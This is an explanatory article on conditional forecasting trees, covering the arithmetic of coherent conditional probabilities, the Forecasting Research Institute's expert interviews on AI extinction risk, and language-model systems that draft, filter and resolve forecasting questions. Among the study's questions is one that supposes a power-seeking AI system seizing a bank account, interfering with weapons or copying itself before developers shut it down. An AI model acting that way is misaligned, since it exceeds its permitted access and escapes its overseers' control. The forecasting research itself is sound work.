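# Language Models Building and Populating Conditional Question Trees

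## What a conditional question tree is

A conditional question tree breaks a distant or difficult forecasting question into nearer events whose outcomes would change the forecast, and records how much each outcome would change it. The Forecasting Research Institute developed the method in interviews with specialists on the risks of artificial intelligence. Researchers have since tried giving parts of the work to language models.

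Some of the questions that matter most to governments will not have answers for decades. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the institute's report on the method, gives the example of whether climate change will kill or displace more than 2 billion people by 2100. People setting climate policy now cannot wait for the outcome, and two forecasters who disagree about it are unlikely to learn which of them was closer. Forecasts also lose accuracy the further ahead they reach, as the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) notes. A more manageable question is what the average global temperature will be in 2040. Its answer will not settle what happens by 2100, but it will arrive sixty years sooner and remove some of the uncertainty.

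### Ultimate questions and cruxes

The *ultimate question* (U) is the distant or hard question that the tree is meant to inform. A *crux* (C) is a nearer question whose answer would change the forecast of U. Both are yes/no questions, and P(U) and P(C) are the probabilities that they resolve "yes". A *node* is any event in the tree, including cruxes, the ultimate question and any events between them.

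A question can be related to U and still be a poor crux. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models find cruxes, compares three candidates for the question of whether the United States will enter a recession within two years. The first, whether investment in AI data centres will level off or shrink within six months, is a concrete event with a direct bearing on the economy. The second, whether the Democratic Party will win the House of Representatives, may also be informative, but its connection to a recession is less direct. The third, whether the economy will show signs of weakness, sounds the most relevant, but two people could look at the same figures and disagree about the answer. *Operationalizing* a vague event like this means turning it into a question with exact resolution criteria and a date, such as whether the official unemployment rate for a specified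 month will exceed a specified figure.

Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, use "crux" in another sense. They run a model many times on the same question and call each complete run a *rollout*. They then look for sub-questions on which the rollouts disagree and whose answers might have changed the conclusion. One of their questions was whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy. If every rollout gave the same assessment of Frontier's cash position, cash would not be a crux, however important it was.

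### One airline, four numbers

In an invented example, a forecaster gives an airline a 10% chance of going bankrupt within two years. The airline depends on one main credit line, and the forecaster sees a 30% chance that it loses this line within six months. The forecaster puts the chance of bankruptcy at 25% if the airline loses the line and 8% if it keeps it.

| Quantity | Meaning | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
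| P(U) | Bankruptcy within two years | 10% |
| P(C) | Loss of the credit line within six months | 30% |
| P(U\|C) | Bankruptcy, supposing the line is lost | 25% |
| P(U\|not C) | Bankruptcy, supposing the line is kept | 8% |

The last two are *conditional probabilities*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the standard definition, which is the probability that both events happen divided by the probability of the event being assumed. In symbols, P(U|C) = P(U and C) / P(C).

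Bankruptcy can come about in two ways, with the credit line lost or with it intact, and no third way exists. The *law of total probability* adds the two together:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

Using the forecaster's last three numbers, the right-hand side is 0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.08 = 0.131. That implies a 13.1% chance of bankruptcy, but the forecaster said 10%.

| | Credit line lost | Credit line kept | Total |
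|---|---|---|---|
| Bankrupt | 7.5% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Not bankrupt | 22.5% | 64.4% | 86.9% |
| Total | 30% | 70% | 100% |

A table like this one, with a probability for every combination of outcomes, is a *joint distribution*. A set of probabilities is *coherent* if one joint distribution could produce all of them. With a single crux, the set is coherent if it satisfies the law of total probability. The forecaster's set is incoherent because the last three numbers determine every cell, and the top row does not add up to 10%.

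The conflict is easy to miss because P(U) is a weighted average of the two conditional forecasts, and 10% lies between 8% and 25% as it should. But a P(U) of 10% requires the chance of losing the credit line to be about 12%, and the forecaster said 30%. The forecaster could lower that chance to 12%, keep it at 30% and cut P(U|not C) to about 3.6%, or raise the chance of bankruptcy to 13.1%. The arithmetic doesn't show which number was wrong.

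*Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) gives a reason to trust the new figure. It describes an expert who starts at 10%, thinks about a related event, and finds that the conditional forecasts imply 13%. On Molly's account, the exercise has clarified what the expert believes, and the inconsistency is a sign that the related event matters. This is persuasive if the 10% was a quick guess, but less so if the forecaster drew it from a long record of airline failures and made up the conditional figures on the spot.

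McCaslin and colleagues checked their participants' answers against a weaker condition, that P(U) be greater than P(C) × P(U|C). The airline forecasts meet this condition, since 10% is more than 7.5%. The check is mostly sufficient when nobody has stated P(U|not C), because it can then be calculated from the other three probabilities. When a forecaster states all four, finding the error requires checking them against the full law.

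### From one crux to many

The airline has troubles besides its bank. The simplest way to add them is a flat list, in which every crux bears directly on U and has its own pair of conditional forecasts. One example Molly gives is the project behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The project brought together 22 generalist forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about AI risk.

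A list is quick to fill in, but it doesn't show how the cruxes are related. Suppose the second crux is a downgrade of the airline's credit rating. Downgrades and lost credit lines tend to happen together, so a forecaster who knows about one already has much of the information the other would provide. Anyone who applies both updates in full will count the same bad news twice.

A *Bayesian network* deals with this by recording the dependence. It is a graph of events joined by arrows, with no path that leads from an event back to itself. The events with arrows into a given event are its *parents*, and each event has a table giving its probability under every combination of its parents' outcomes. If the downgrade and the lost credit line are both parents of bankruptcy, the table for bankruptcy has four rows, one each for both happening, only the first, only the second, and neither. This removes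 the double counting, but the table doubles in size with each yes/no parent. Three parents need eight rows and ten need 1,024, which is more probabilities than any expert will estimate carefully.

A *conditional tree* is intermediate between the two. McCaslin and colleagues define it as a simplified Bayesian network of events that may or may not occur, where each connection gives the factor by which the next event becomes more or less likely. In their example, which uses made-up figures, knowing that someone is vaccinated halves the probability that they are infected with a disease. Learning next that the person has been exposed multiplies it by 3.5, so a vaccinated and exposed person has 1.75 times the probability the forecaster started with. The second factor applies to someone already known to be vaccinated, and a flat list cannot record that condition. A tree is less complete than a full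 network, because it can follow a few chosen paths and leave the other combinations blank, but it is easy to learn. The people McCaslin and colleagues interviewed picked up the basics in about ten minutes.

Other organizations break questions down without putting numbers on the connections. The RAND Forecasting Initiative divides a strategic issue into drivers, the drivers into sub-drivers where necessary, and these into signals, which are specific metrics or events that people can forecast. Analysts and subject experts then judge how the forecasts fit together and present the result as a dashboard, a report or an index. This method keeps the hierarchy of a tree, but it relies on their judgement to connect the signals back to the strategic issue, whereas a conditional tree uses probabilities that others can check.

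### Conditional questions on forecasting platforms

The smallest possible tree has one crux and one ultimate question. Metaculus (2023), a public forecasting platform, offers this as a "conditional pair", in which users link a "parent" question to a "child" question and forecast the child twice, once for each outcome of the parent. In its example, the parent was whether Microsoft's search engine Bing would reach 5% of the search market by March 2024, and the child was whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's owner, would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. Users put the child at 56% if Bing reached 5% and 44% if it did not. Conditional pairs reveal disagreements that separate questions hide, because two people can give identical forecasts for Bing and for Alphabet but disagree considerably about how one affects the other.

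Metaculus scores only the branch whose condition comes true. A common score for yes/no forecasts is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), where lower is better. Scores of this kind can't be calculated for a forecast whose condition failed. If the invented airline keeps its credit line, nobody will find out whether 25% was a good estimate. The wait can also be long. In August 2024, the platform opened ten questions from the Forecasting Research Institute's study as a series, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), with an end date in July 2100.

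Prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability, treat the failed branch in much the same way, returning everyone's stake if the condition is not met. Dynomight (2022), in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, looks at a set of markets that used internet points to bet on whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat during 2022. The price was 6% for nuclear use, 5% for NATO declaring a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and 18% for nuclear use if NATO declared one. No market covered nuclear use without a no-fly zone, but its probability follows from the law of total probability: (0.06 − 0.05 × 0.18) / 0.95, or about 5.4%.

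### Learning that something happened, and making it happen

The prices of 18% and 5.4% do not establish that declaring a no-fly zone would more than triple the danger, though Dynomight thinks it probably would. They could be the same if the declaration did nothing by itself and merely revealed that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had supposed, and so more likely to take other steps that led to war.

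P(U|C) is the probability of U for someone who learns that C has happened, which may differ from the probability of U for someone who brings C about. Woodward (2007) uses a classic example in which air pressure governs both a barometer's reading and the arrival of a storm. A falling needle is good evidence of a storm, but pushing the needle down with a finger has no effect on the weather. Pushing the needle is an *intervention*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as setting a variable by a process that overrides its usual causes (here, air pressure) and leaves the rest of the system alone.

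The 25% for the airline is ambiguous in the same way. Banks withdraw credit from companies whose accounts worry them, so losing the credit line would be evidence of trouble in the accounts as well as a loss of cash. If a regulator instead ordered the bank to stop lending to all airlines, the airline would lose the line whatever state its accounts were in, and its chance of bankruptcy might be well under 25%. The chance might not be much lower if the cash was all that kept the airline flying, and we can't tell from the four numbers which is true.

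Placing cruxes earlier in time than U helps a little, because a bankruptcy next year cannot cause the loss of a credit line this spring. But Dynomight points out that the order of events does not rule out a hidden common cause, such as the state of the accounts here. The dependable remedy is to choose at random whether C happens, which breaks the link between C and its usual causes, but few people would want a bank or a military alliance to do that. McCaslin and colleagues did not require the connections in their trees to be causal. A reader can therefore learn from the trees which events to watch for, but needs a further argument about causes to know which events to prevent.

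### The work a model can take over

McCaslin and colleagues say that the main drawback of the method is the labour it takes, and they suggest that language models could help to generate or filter the questions. Models could do more than that. For the airline, a model could propose cruxes that the forecaster had not considered, such as a pilots' strike or a jump in the price of fuel, and word each so that it would resolve clearly. It could arrange them, for example by placing the fuel price before the credit line if expensive fuel is what would alarm the bank. It could estimate the probabilities and correct any that contradict each other, as the 10% and the 13.1% do. It could also rank the cruxes by *value of information*, which is how much a forecaster can expect the answer to a crux to change or sharpen the forecast of U.

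Most of the evidence covers only one of these jobs at a time. Few studies directly compare a whole tree built by a model with one built by experts.

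## How human experts built trees about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute tried its method on one subject, the risk that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction by 2100. The study ran from May 2022 to October 2023, and McCaslin and colleagues published it in August 2024. Experts proposed cruxes in interviews, a team of writers turned them into questions with exact resolution criteria, and forecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their minds.

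### An hour with each expert

The team interviewed 21 experts on AI and its risks and three *superforecasters*, generalist forecasters with a documented record of high accuracy. It wanted both worried and unworried people among those who expected powerful AI soon and those who expected it late. But it found its experts through its funders and its own contacts, and most of them were worried. Thirteen of the 21 put the chance of extinction above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. In an earlier tournament that the institute ran, the median expert had said 3%. The team included the three superforecasters, who all gave estimates below 10%, partly to offset the high proportion of worried experts.

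Each interview lasted about an hour. After briefly explaining the method, the interviewer asked for P(U), the probability of extinction, defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000 before 2100 with AI as a direct or proximate cause. For the first node, the interviewer asked which event by 2030 would raise this estimate most, among events the interviewee thought at least 10% likely. The interviewee suggested several events, picked the best one or joined two with an "and" or an "or", and gave a new probability of extinction assuming it happened. They then did the same for 2050 and 2070, so most interviews traced one path of worsening signs. For these later nodes, interviewees could apply the 10% threshold assuming that the earlier events on the path had already happened.

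Some experts expected AI to transform the world well before 2050, so the interviewers began letting experts choose their own dates. Experts who started with a very high estimate could not raise it much, so the interviewers sometimes asked them for events that would lower it. Despite the 10% rule, experts tended to suggest dramatic, improbable events rather than duller, more likely ones.

On average, an interviewee's P(U) was 1.89 times as high when they supposed that the chosen event happened. The interviewers did not ask for P(C), the probability of the event itself, an omission that McCaslin and colleagues regret. A crux that would double the risk is more worth watching if it has a 30% chance of happening than if it has a 10% chance, so the interviews alone cannot show how informative the experts' cruxes were to the experts themselves. The script that the team published for others to use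 includes the question.

### Turning a worry into a question

One expert's idea was a "warning shot" in which AI shuts many people out of an important part of public administration, for example by blacklisting them, and the response is feeble. The experts lacked the time and practice to turn such ideas into precise questions, so a team of eight did it. A writer drafted several versions of each question and looked for cases where it would resolve "yes" even though the expert's worry had not come true, or "no" even though it had. The writers also adjusted thresholds that made either answer almost certain, because forecasters learn little from an answer they already expect.

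The blacklist became a question about "administrative disempowerment". It resolves "yes" if AI systems do any one of five things in a country by 2030, such as keeping 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election or restricting the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months. The question text includes the size of the US No Fly List in 2016, 81,000 people, to give forecasters a sense of scale. The final criteria omit the feeble response that was part of the expert's idea.

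McCaslin and colleagues count 75 questions from the interviews, although their appendix marks 15 of these as never completed, some because they were too similar to others. Alignment (whether AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and harms from AI account for 40% of the topic labels in the interview set, compared with 19% in the set of 265 AI questions that the team collected from forecasting platforms. The platform questions are more often about AI's capabilities, investment in AI, or its social and economic effects.

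### Rating the questions

Spending 20 minutes on each of the 75 questions would have taken each forecaster 25 hours, so eight superforecasters first made quick estimates of P(C) and P(U|C), taking about a minute per question. Five of the researchers' colleagues and collaborators, who knew the worried experts' views well, stood in for those experts at this stage.

In the main survey, the same eight superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of 13 questions, 11 from the interviews and two from forecasting platforms. Eleven experts each answered three or six of the 13, chosen at random, so only four to six experts answered any one question. A later survey of the superforecasters added eight more platform questions and two interview questions that the snap judgements had eliminated, bringing their totals to 13 interview questions and 10 platform questions.

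The score is the *percent of maximum value of information*, the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about U that the answer is expected to remove. A question would score 100% if its answer were certain to settle U. The table shows the superforecasters' average scores for the top five interview questions and the top three platform questions.

| Question | Source | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes over a million deaths by 2050, with an ineffectual response | Interviews | 6.34% |
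| AI causes administrative disempowerment by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI system by 2050 | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Experts judge by 2030 that extinction-level pathogens are feasible and cheap | Interviews | 1.37% |
| OpenAI announces by mid-2027 that it has solved the alignment of superintelligence | Platforms | 0.28% |
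| AI passes the Turing test set in a well-known bet before 2030 | Platforms | 0.27% |
| Brain emulation is the first route to human-level digital intelligence | Platforms | 0.23% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all 10 platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = .025, meaning a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 40 if the two kinds were equally informative). Among questions resolving later, those from the interviews were on average 11 times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

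The top question requires AI to kill more than a million people within a year without any human intending it. A panel of experts must then find that the world's response over the next two years has cut the chance of a similar disaster by less than 10%. The less extreme shutdown question resolves "yes" if developers try to disable or destroy a system that cost at least $5 million because it has done something such as seize control of a bank account, interfere with weapons or copy itself. Two platform questions, on whether AI will generate a high-quality full-length film and whether a language model will beat a top grandmaster at chess, scored 0.00%. Even the best question leaves the average superforecaster with almost 94% of the original uncertainty.

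### What the scores depend on

A high score means that people *expect* to learn a lot from the answer. We don't know whether they would change their minds as they predict, or whether they would be right to. McCaslin and colleagues note that most research on forecasting accuracy covers periods of up to two years, and that conditional forecasts have had little testing over any period. The forecasters in their study often struggled at first to make their conditional forecasts coherent.

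With only eight raters, one person can largely determine a question's average score. Most of administrative disempowerment's 3.55% comes from one superforecaster, who gave it a 0.5% chance of happening but would raise P(U) from 0.1% to 10% if it did. This person therefore put the chance of the event happening and extinction following at 0.05% (0.5% × 10%), half of their total extinction risk, which gave the question a score of 25% for them. The other seven averaged about 0.5%, which is still higher than the score of the best platform question. McCaslin and colleagues argue for keeping such answers in the average because an outlier among eight people may represent a real faction in a larger group. However, the same person's score for the question was only 1.8% in the snap round two months earlier. Their score for the pathogen question fell from 43% to 1.2% over the same period, though its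 wording had changed.

Other raters were inconsistent too. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between the one-minute and 20-minute scores was 0.03, which is almost no relation. Every respondent's answers in the snap round gave deep-learning revenue a score of zero, but it came second among the 2030 questions in the main survey. For the later questions the correlation was 0.99, but it was only 0.1 to 0.4 for those outside the top two. The snap round also eliminated the question about a million deaths, which later scored highest of all. It was probably eliminated because the team ranked questions by their median score, which one person's strong opinion barely affects.

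When an average probability is this low, small changes by one or two forecasters can multiply it. The superforecasters' average P(U) was 0.25% in July 2023. When seven of them took a follow-up survey on combinations of questions in early 2024, the average was 0.94%, because one had gone from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%.

The order of the questions in the table therefore means little, and in the main survey no difference between any two questions was statistically significant. The advantage of the interview questions as a group is better supported, but the comparison favoured them. The team picked the platform questions mainly for the number of people who had forecast them, and people forecast questions for many reasons besides what the answers would reveal about extinction. Most of the interview questions had passed a filter meant to find informative ones, and the superforecasters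 who supplied the snap judgements also gave the final ratings. This may not have helped the 2030 questions much, given how poorly the two rounds agreed. Putting all 265 platform questions through the same filter would better show how much the interviews themselves contributed.

The ninefold figure also comes entirely from superforecasters. The experts rated only two platform questions. One of them, on whether machines will match human intelligence by 2040, scored 4.19%, higher than all but two of the interview questions they saw.

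### Experts and superforecasters wanted different questions

The experts in the main survey put the risk of extinction at 16.8% on average, about 67 times the superforecasters' figure. The two groups also disagreed about what would change their minds.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| No aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070 | 14.71% | 0.37% |
| AI spending is high, alignment is hard and politicians pay little attention by 2070 | 10.19% | 0.54% |
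| Machines match human intelligence by 2040 | 4.19% | 0.14% |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI system by 2050 | 3.00% | 1.59% |
| AI causes administrative disempowerment by 2030 | 1.26% | 3.55% |
| Experts judge by 2030 that extinction-level pathogens are feasible and cheap | 0.18% | 1.37% |

Both groups found concrete harms informative, but only the experts put much weight on alignment. The first question in the table moved the two groups' estimates of extinction risk in opposite directions. It resolves "yes" if no AI system both does very well on tests of general knowledge and programming and convinces researchers that it is aligned. On average, a "yes" would multiply the experts' estimate by 1.5 and the superforecasters' by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters thought a world without aligned AGI would probably have no AGI at all.

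The experts also expected to learn much more from distant questions, which averaged 5.9%, than from those resolving by 2030, which averaged 0.63% (p = .043). This is a drawback in a method meant to give early warning, because the questions the experts expected to learn most from would take decades to resolve. The superforecasters showed almost no difference between the two kinds of question.

The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration on AI risk found a similar division. The worried group's top cruxes concerned alignment, while the sceptics' concerned lethal technologies and harmful power-seeking by AI. The agreement between the projects is weaker evidence than it seems, because all eight superforecasters and many of the worried experts took part in both. Neither project can show whether the division comes from people's professions or from how worried they already were,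 because every expert rater was worried and no superforecaster was.

How a person or model turns a vague idea like "warning shot" into a precise question may determine which way the answer moves the forecast. When the Forecasting Research Institute summarized the study on an online forum, a reader asked why experts thought extinction more than twice as likely after a warning shot as without one, since a scare might spur governments to act. The institute replied that only four to six experts had rated each question, and that administrative disempowerment might not provoke a useful reaction. In the adversarial collaboration, the question had been about warning shots that killed many people or did great damage, and a "yes" would have lowered the worried group's estimate.

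### The cost, and attempts to repeat the study

Experts were willing to be interviewed for an hour but much less willing to rate questions afterwards. Each rating requires two forecasts, and a careful forecast can mean reading long criteria and looking up how often similar events have happened. McCaslin and colleagues recommend the full procedure only for very important, well-funded research topics. For other topics, they suggest shorter interviews that each produce one or two finished questions. They think language models or paid crowds could generate and filter questions, and that models could also help draw out and synthesize the experts' ideas.

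Filtering looks like the easiest of these jobs to hand over to a model, because the colleagues who stood in for the experts predicted the experts' ratings poorly. A question about AI making purchases on its own, which the team had drawn at random from the bottom half of the first ranking, came second among the experts' 2030 questions. But a model's filter would be hard to check, because the human ratings were inconsistent from one round to the next. Replacing the interviews with a model that proposes cruxes by itself risks missing ideas, since many of the experts said that the format had prompted ideas they would not otherwise have had.

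The Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have published a repeat of the whole procedure. McCaslin and colleagues mention an experiment with conditional trees for baseball games, whose outcomes are known quickly, but give no results. The institute's *About FRI* describes expert panels, adversarial collaboration and conditional forecasts of policies, but does not mention trees.

Public versions of the questions have drawn few forecasters. On Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, 12 people had put the chance at 70% by October 2024, compared with averages of 38% among the study's superforecasters and 54% among its experts. Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) is not comparable with the original question because its forecasters assume the deaths occur and estimate only the chance that the response will be inadequate. Its 22 forecasters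 put that chance at 69%, whereas the superforecasters had given about 6% to the deaths and the poor response together. McCaslin and colleagues propose surveying their participants again once the first questions resolve in 2030, to see whether the participants' estimates of extinction risk have changed as they predicted.

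## How models propose and word candidate questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's interviews led to 75 questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) describe a system of language models that drafted 14,073 questions in six days, of which they kept 1,499. Telling which drafts are usable is harder than producing them. In a conditional tree, a question's answer must also help predict the answer to the ultimate question, which most existing filters do not check.

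### From a news story to a finished question

A pipeline that builds a question tree starts with the ultimate question and recent news. When Dai and colleagues asked models for cruxes, they supplied the question, its description, a deadline for the crux, the current date and up to ten news articles published before that date. Without the articles, a model would have no information about events after its training data ends.

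Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch wanted a large set of unrelated questions for testing AI forecasters, so they started from 2,500 "seed" texts instead of an ultimate question. Most were news articles, and 500 were explanations of revenue forecasts for large American companies. They found that without seeds, models proposed topics that were too broad, repetitive or out of touch with current events.

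The system uses *agents*, models that can search the web and take several steps before answering. In earlier trials without web search, models invented sources and wrote questions that sounded reasonable but were already settled, such as whether a space mission would fly by the end of 2025 when it had already been delayed to 2026. One agent read each seed and drafted up to seven rough questions. Another turned each rough question into a finished one, with definitions, a date range, background and a source for the answer. Its instructions suggest replacing a vague event with a measurable part of it. For example, it could ask whether either China or Taiwan will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours, rather than whether they will go to war, because "missile" is easier to define than "war".

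Separate agents then graded the finished questions. One judged whether more research would lead to a better forecast, another whether the wording was ambiguous, and another whether an AI agent could find the answer. A question needed the top grade from all three. After duplicates were removed, about 11% of the candidates were left. Running so many agents is expensive, though FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* says it costs far less than forecasting the same questions at an expert level.

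### What the filters catch and miss

The agent judged ambiguity by considering whether ten people reading the question and its source would agree on the answer. It also had to open the source and report the current value to check that the question could be resolved. An expert forecaster resolved a random 100 of the 1,499 questions by hand and found that three had no valid answer despite these checks. In two cases the named source did not publish the required data, and in the third a US government shutdown had halted data collection.

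From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of their questions were unusable, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. They say their system does better than the human-run platform, but the 95% interval is 1.1% to 8.4%, so the two rates could be the same. A question can be usable without being good, and professional forecasters accepted only about three-quarters of a sample of 149. All the questions resolved within three months, whereas a crux for 2030 leaves much more time for a source to close or change its methods.

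Questions written as cruxes fail for similar reasons. Dai and colleagues examined 50 that they could not resolve, and half depended on data that was unavailable or too obscure to retrieve. Another 16 concerned things that are hard to observe, such as whether at least two women would appear on the cover of *TIME* in a given period. Resolving that question as "no" requires checking every issue. The other nine had dates that did not match the event or the release of the data.

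A researcher might write questions about past events to test a method without waiting years, but settled questions are harder to avoid this way than with live news. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated about 745,000 candidate questions from 248,000 articles to train a forecasting model. A checking model rejected 60% of them, most often because the article did not clearly settle the answer. More than 40% of the questions it then selected leaked information about the answer, although the instructions had forbidden this. After rewriting and further filtering, 52,183 remained. Later news can also overturn the recorded answer. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes contradictory questions that arose because one article reported a politician's election plans and a later one reported his withdrawal.

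Predictable questions are harder to catch. Bosse and colleagues planned to drop any question that a model considered less than 2% or more than 98% likely to resolve "yes", but they found so few that they kept them. Questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months later turned out to resolve "no" almost every time. A forecaster who knows this pattern will learn little from such a crux. But a strict rule against lopsided questions would discard useful ones. The instructions for finishing a question recommend a probability between 30% and 70%, but the Forecasting Research Institute's highest-scoring question averaged only about 6%.

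To find duplicates, Bosse and colleagues grouped questions with similar meanings and had a model look for repeats within each group. They had another model compare 180 random pairs from the same topics, and it found no duplicates. This is a weak test, because the largest topic had 337 questions, and two drawn at random would rarely match even if the topic contained duplicates. Questions in narrow topics, such as the COP30 climate summit and Iran's nuclear programme, overlapped much more than the rest. The cruxes in a tree all concern one ultimate question, so they are likely to overlap too.

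A crux can pass all these checks and still just restate the ultimate question. "Will the airline go bankrupt within six months?" is clear, unsettled and easy to resolve, and a "yes" would settle whether the airline goes bankrupt within two years. But it gives no earlier warning and does not explain what might cause the bankruptcy. Ranking by informativeness would not remove it, because restatements score well. Dai and colleagues told their models not to repeat the ultimate question with an earlier deadline or tighter criteria. Such instructions can fail, as the leaked answers show, so a pipeline that builds question trees needs a separate check for restatements.

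### Finding out the answers

Once a crux's date arrives, someone has to establish what happened. Bosse and colleagues used three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and added one running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for the 131 questions on which the three disagreed. When checked against the expert's answers to the sample of 100, the system had given two wrong answers and had answered two questions that it should have declared void. Its estimated error rate is 4.9%, with an interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The manual work took an average of 13 minutes per question.

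The agents had particular trouble with obscure events that may not have happened. The Gemini agents, for example, gave the wrong answer on whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list under certain orders. Bosse and colleagues point out that finding no reports of an addition does not prove there was none. In a tree, an error like this changes the forecast of the ultimate question. If the invented airline lost its credit line and an agent missed it, the forecast of bankruptcy would go to 8% instead of 25%.

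### Starting from research papers

Questions drawn from the news cover only the kinds of events that the press reports, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes, and can miss important developments. Hillebrandt's *Paper-to-Forecast* (2026) draws questions from research papers instead. This is closer to interviewing experts, since a paper may explain what a specialist thinks could happen and why.

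Hillebrandt's system splits a paper into chunks of about 16,000 characters. For each chunk, an agent drafts ten questions from claims that could turn out to be false, and the system keeps the best two. It then scores the questions for uncertainty and priority, allows at most three per topic, and rewords and checks them much as Bosse and colleagues did, using their company's software. It also adds a hostile review, in which one agent looks for flaws in the substance of a question and another looks for unlikely outcomes that would make the answer unclear. If either finds a serious problem, another agent rewrites or drops the question. For a report on AI systems capable of cyberattacks, 75 drafts became three finished questions.

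This system also had trouble detecting duplicates, because it compared the text of the questions, and forecasting questions share much standard wording, such as "by December 31, 2027". Raising the similarity threshold from 0.50 to 0.78 reduced the flagged pairs from 82, most of them false alarms, to two, both genuine duplicates. The higher threshold is more likely to miss two questions that describe the same event in different words.

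*Paper-to-Forecast* is a single author's report on a small trial, and its figures do not fully agree. Hillebrandt reports that the system drafted more than 300 questions across six projects, but the totals for five of them add up to 122, and the sixth has no figure. Sixteen questions reached the forecasting stage. Their deadlines are in late 2027, so there are no outcomes yet. Hillebrandt does not report whether the hostile review improved the questions.

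### Working a vague worry into a question

Even a well-chosen event can make a useless crux if its threshold or date is wrong. Suppose a model proposes "Will the airline run into trouble with its bank?" as a crux for bankruptcy by the end of 2028. A better question would use something observable, such as whether the total that banks have committed to lend the airline, $400 million in this example, will be below $100 million on 30 June 2027.

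This version still has loopholes. Another lender might replace the bank, so the total should include all lenders. The airline might cancel the credit itself after raising money from shareholders, and the question would then resolve "yes" because of good news. If the airline goes bankrupt in March, it may lose the credit as a result, and the crux will only repeat the ultimate question. The accounts for June will also not appear until August, so the answer cannot be due on 30 June. A finished version might read:

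> Will lenders' total committed credit to the airline be below $100 million on 30 June 2027? The answer comes from the half-year accounts, due in August. Credit that the airline cancelled by choice counts as still available. If the airline files for bankruptcy before 30 June, the answer is based on the total in the court documents for the day before the filing. If neither source gives a figure by 31 December 2027, the question is void.

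The threshold of $100 million needs a justification too. The table compares four thresholds, using invented probabilities that fit a single joint distribution with a 13.1% chance of bankruptcy. The last column gives the probability-weighted average change in the bankruptcy forecast.

| Committed credit on 30 June | P(C) | P(U\|C) | P(U\|not C) | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below $400 million | 85% | 14% | 8% | 1.5 points |
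| Below $200 million | 50% | 18.2% | 8% | 5.1 points |
| Below $100 million | 30% | 25% | 8% | 7.1 points |
| Zero | 2% | 50% | 12.3% | 1.5 points |

Almost any airline in this position would see some cut, and almost none would lose everything, so the top and bottom versions usually resolve as expected. The $200 million version is the most uncertain, but it is less informative than the $100 million version because it also counts moderate cuts that have little to do with bankruptcy. Bosse and colleagues told their agent to choose the threshold with the most uncertain outcome, which makes sense for testing forecasters but would produce a worse crux here.

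The choice of event also matters. One of Dai and colleagues' ultimate questions was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. One model's crux was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, while another's required both an arrest and charges. The market price moved considerably when police arrested two suspects, but barely moved when charges followed four days later. Models that seem to agree on a crux often differ in such details. When two closely similar cruxes both included a numerical threshold, the numbers differed in 84% of pairs.

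### Getting beyond the obvious candidates

Filters can only choose among the questions a model has drafted, and models tend to produce the same ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which uses a collection of 26,000 real open-ended requests, found that individual models repeated themselves and that different models gave very similar answers. Dai and colleagues found that different models' cruxes for the same ultimate question had an average similarity of 0.75, out of a maximum of 1. But any two cruxes for the same question will share some vocabulary, so this figure does not show that models are more alike than people would be.

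Using several models, or asking for more creativity, may add little variety. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) found that instructions encouraging creativity made models' responses slightly more varied, but people's responses still varied more. In *IDEAFix* (2026), prompting made individual ideas more novel, but the models still proposed a similar range of mostly digital and technological solutions.

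Assigning different viewpoints appears to help more. Moon (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, generated sets of contrasting personas, or descriptions of the person a model should answer as. On a standard creativity test, this made responses 78.8% more diverse than giving the task alone, and 98.5% of them were still valid. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) combined personas with instructions to list short ideas and then make them bolder and more distinct, which produced more diverse product ideas than people did. For the airline, a model could propose cruxes as a bank's credit officer and then as a negotiator for the pilots' union. However, these experiments did not involve forecasting questions, and an unusual crux may be irrelevant. A useful test would count how many informative cruxes each viewpoint adds.

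Scenarios are another source of candidates, because the events that separate one possible future from another could serve as cruxes. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) reports that language models already generate scenarios for industry, including unlikely ones. In *Polyscene* (2026), Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi object that such stories read smoothly but often become inconsistent, and they use a conventional planning program instead. An analyst specifies the possible events, what each one requires and what it changes, and the program finds every outcome reachable within a set number of events.

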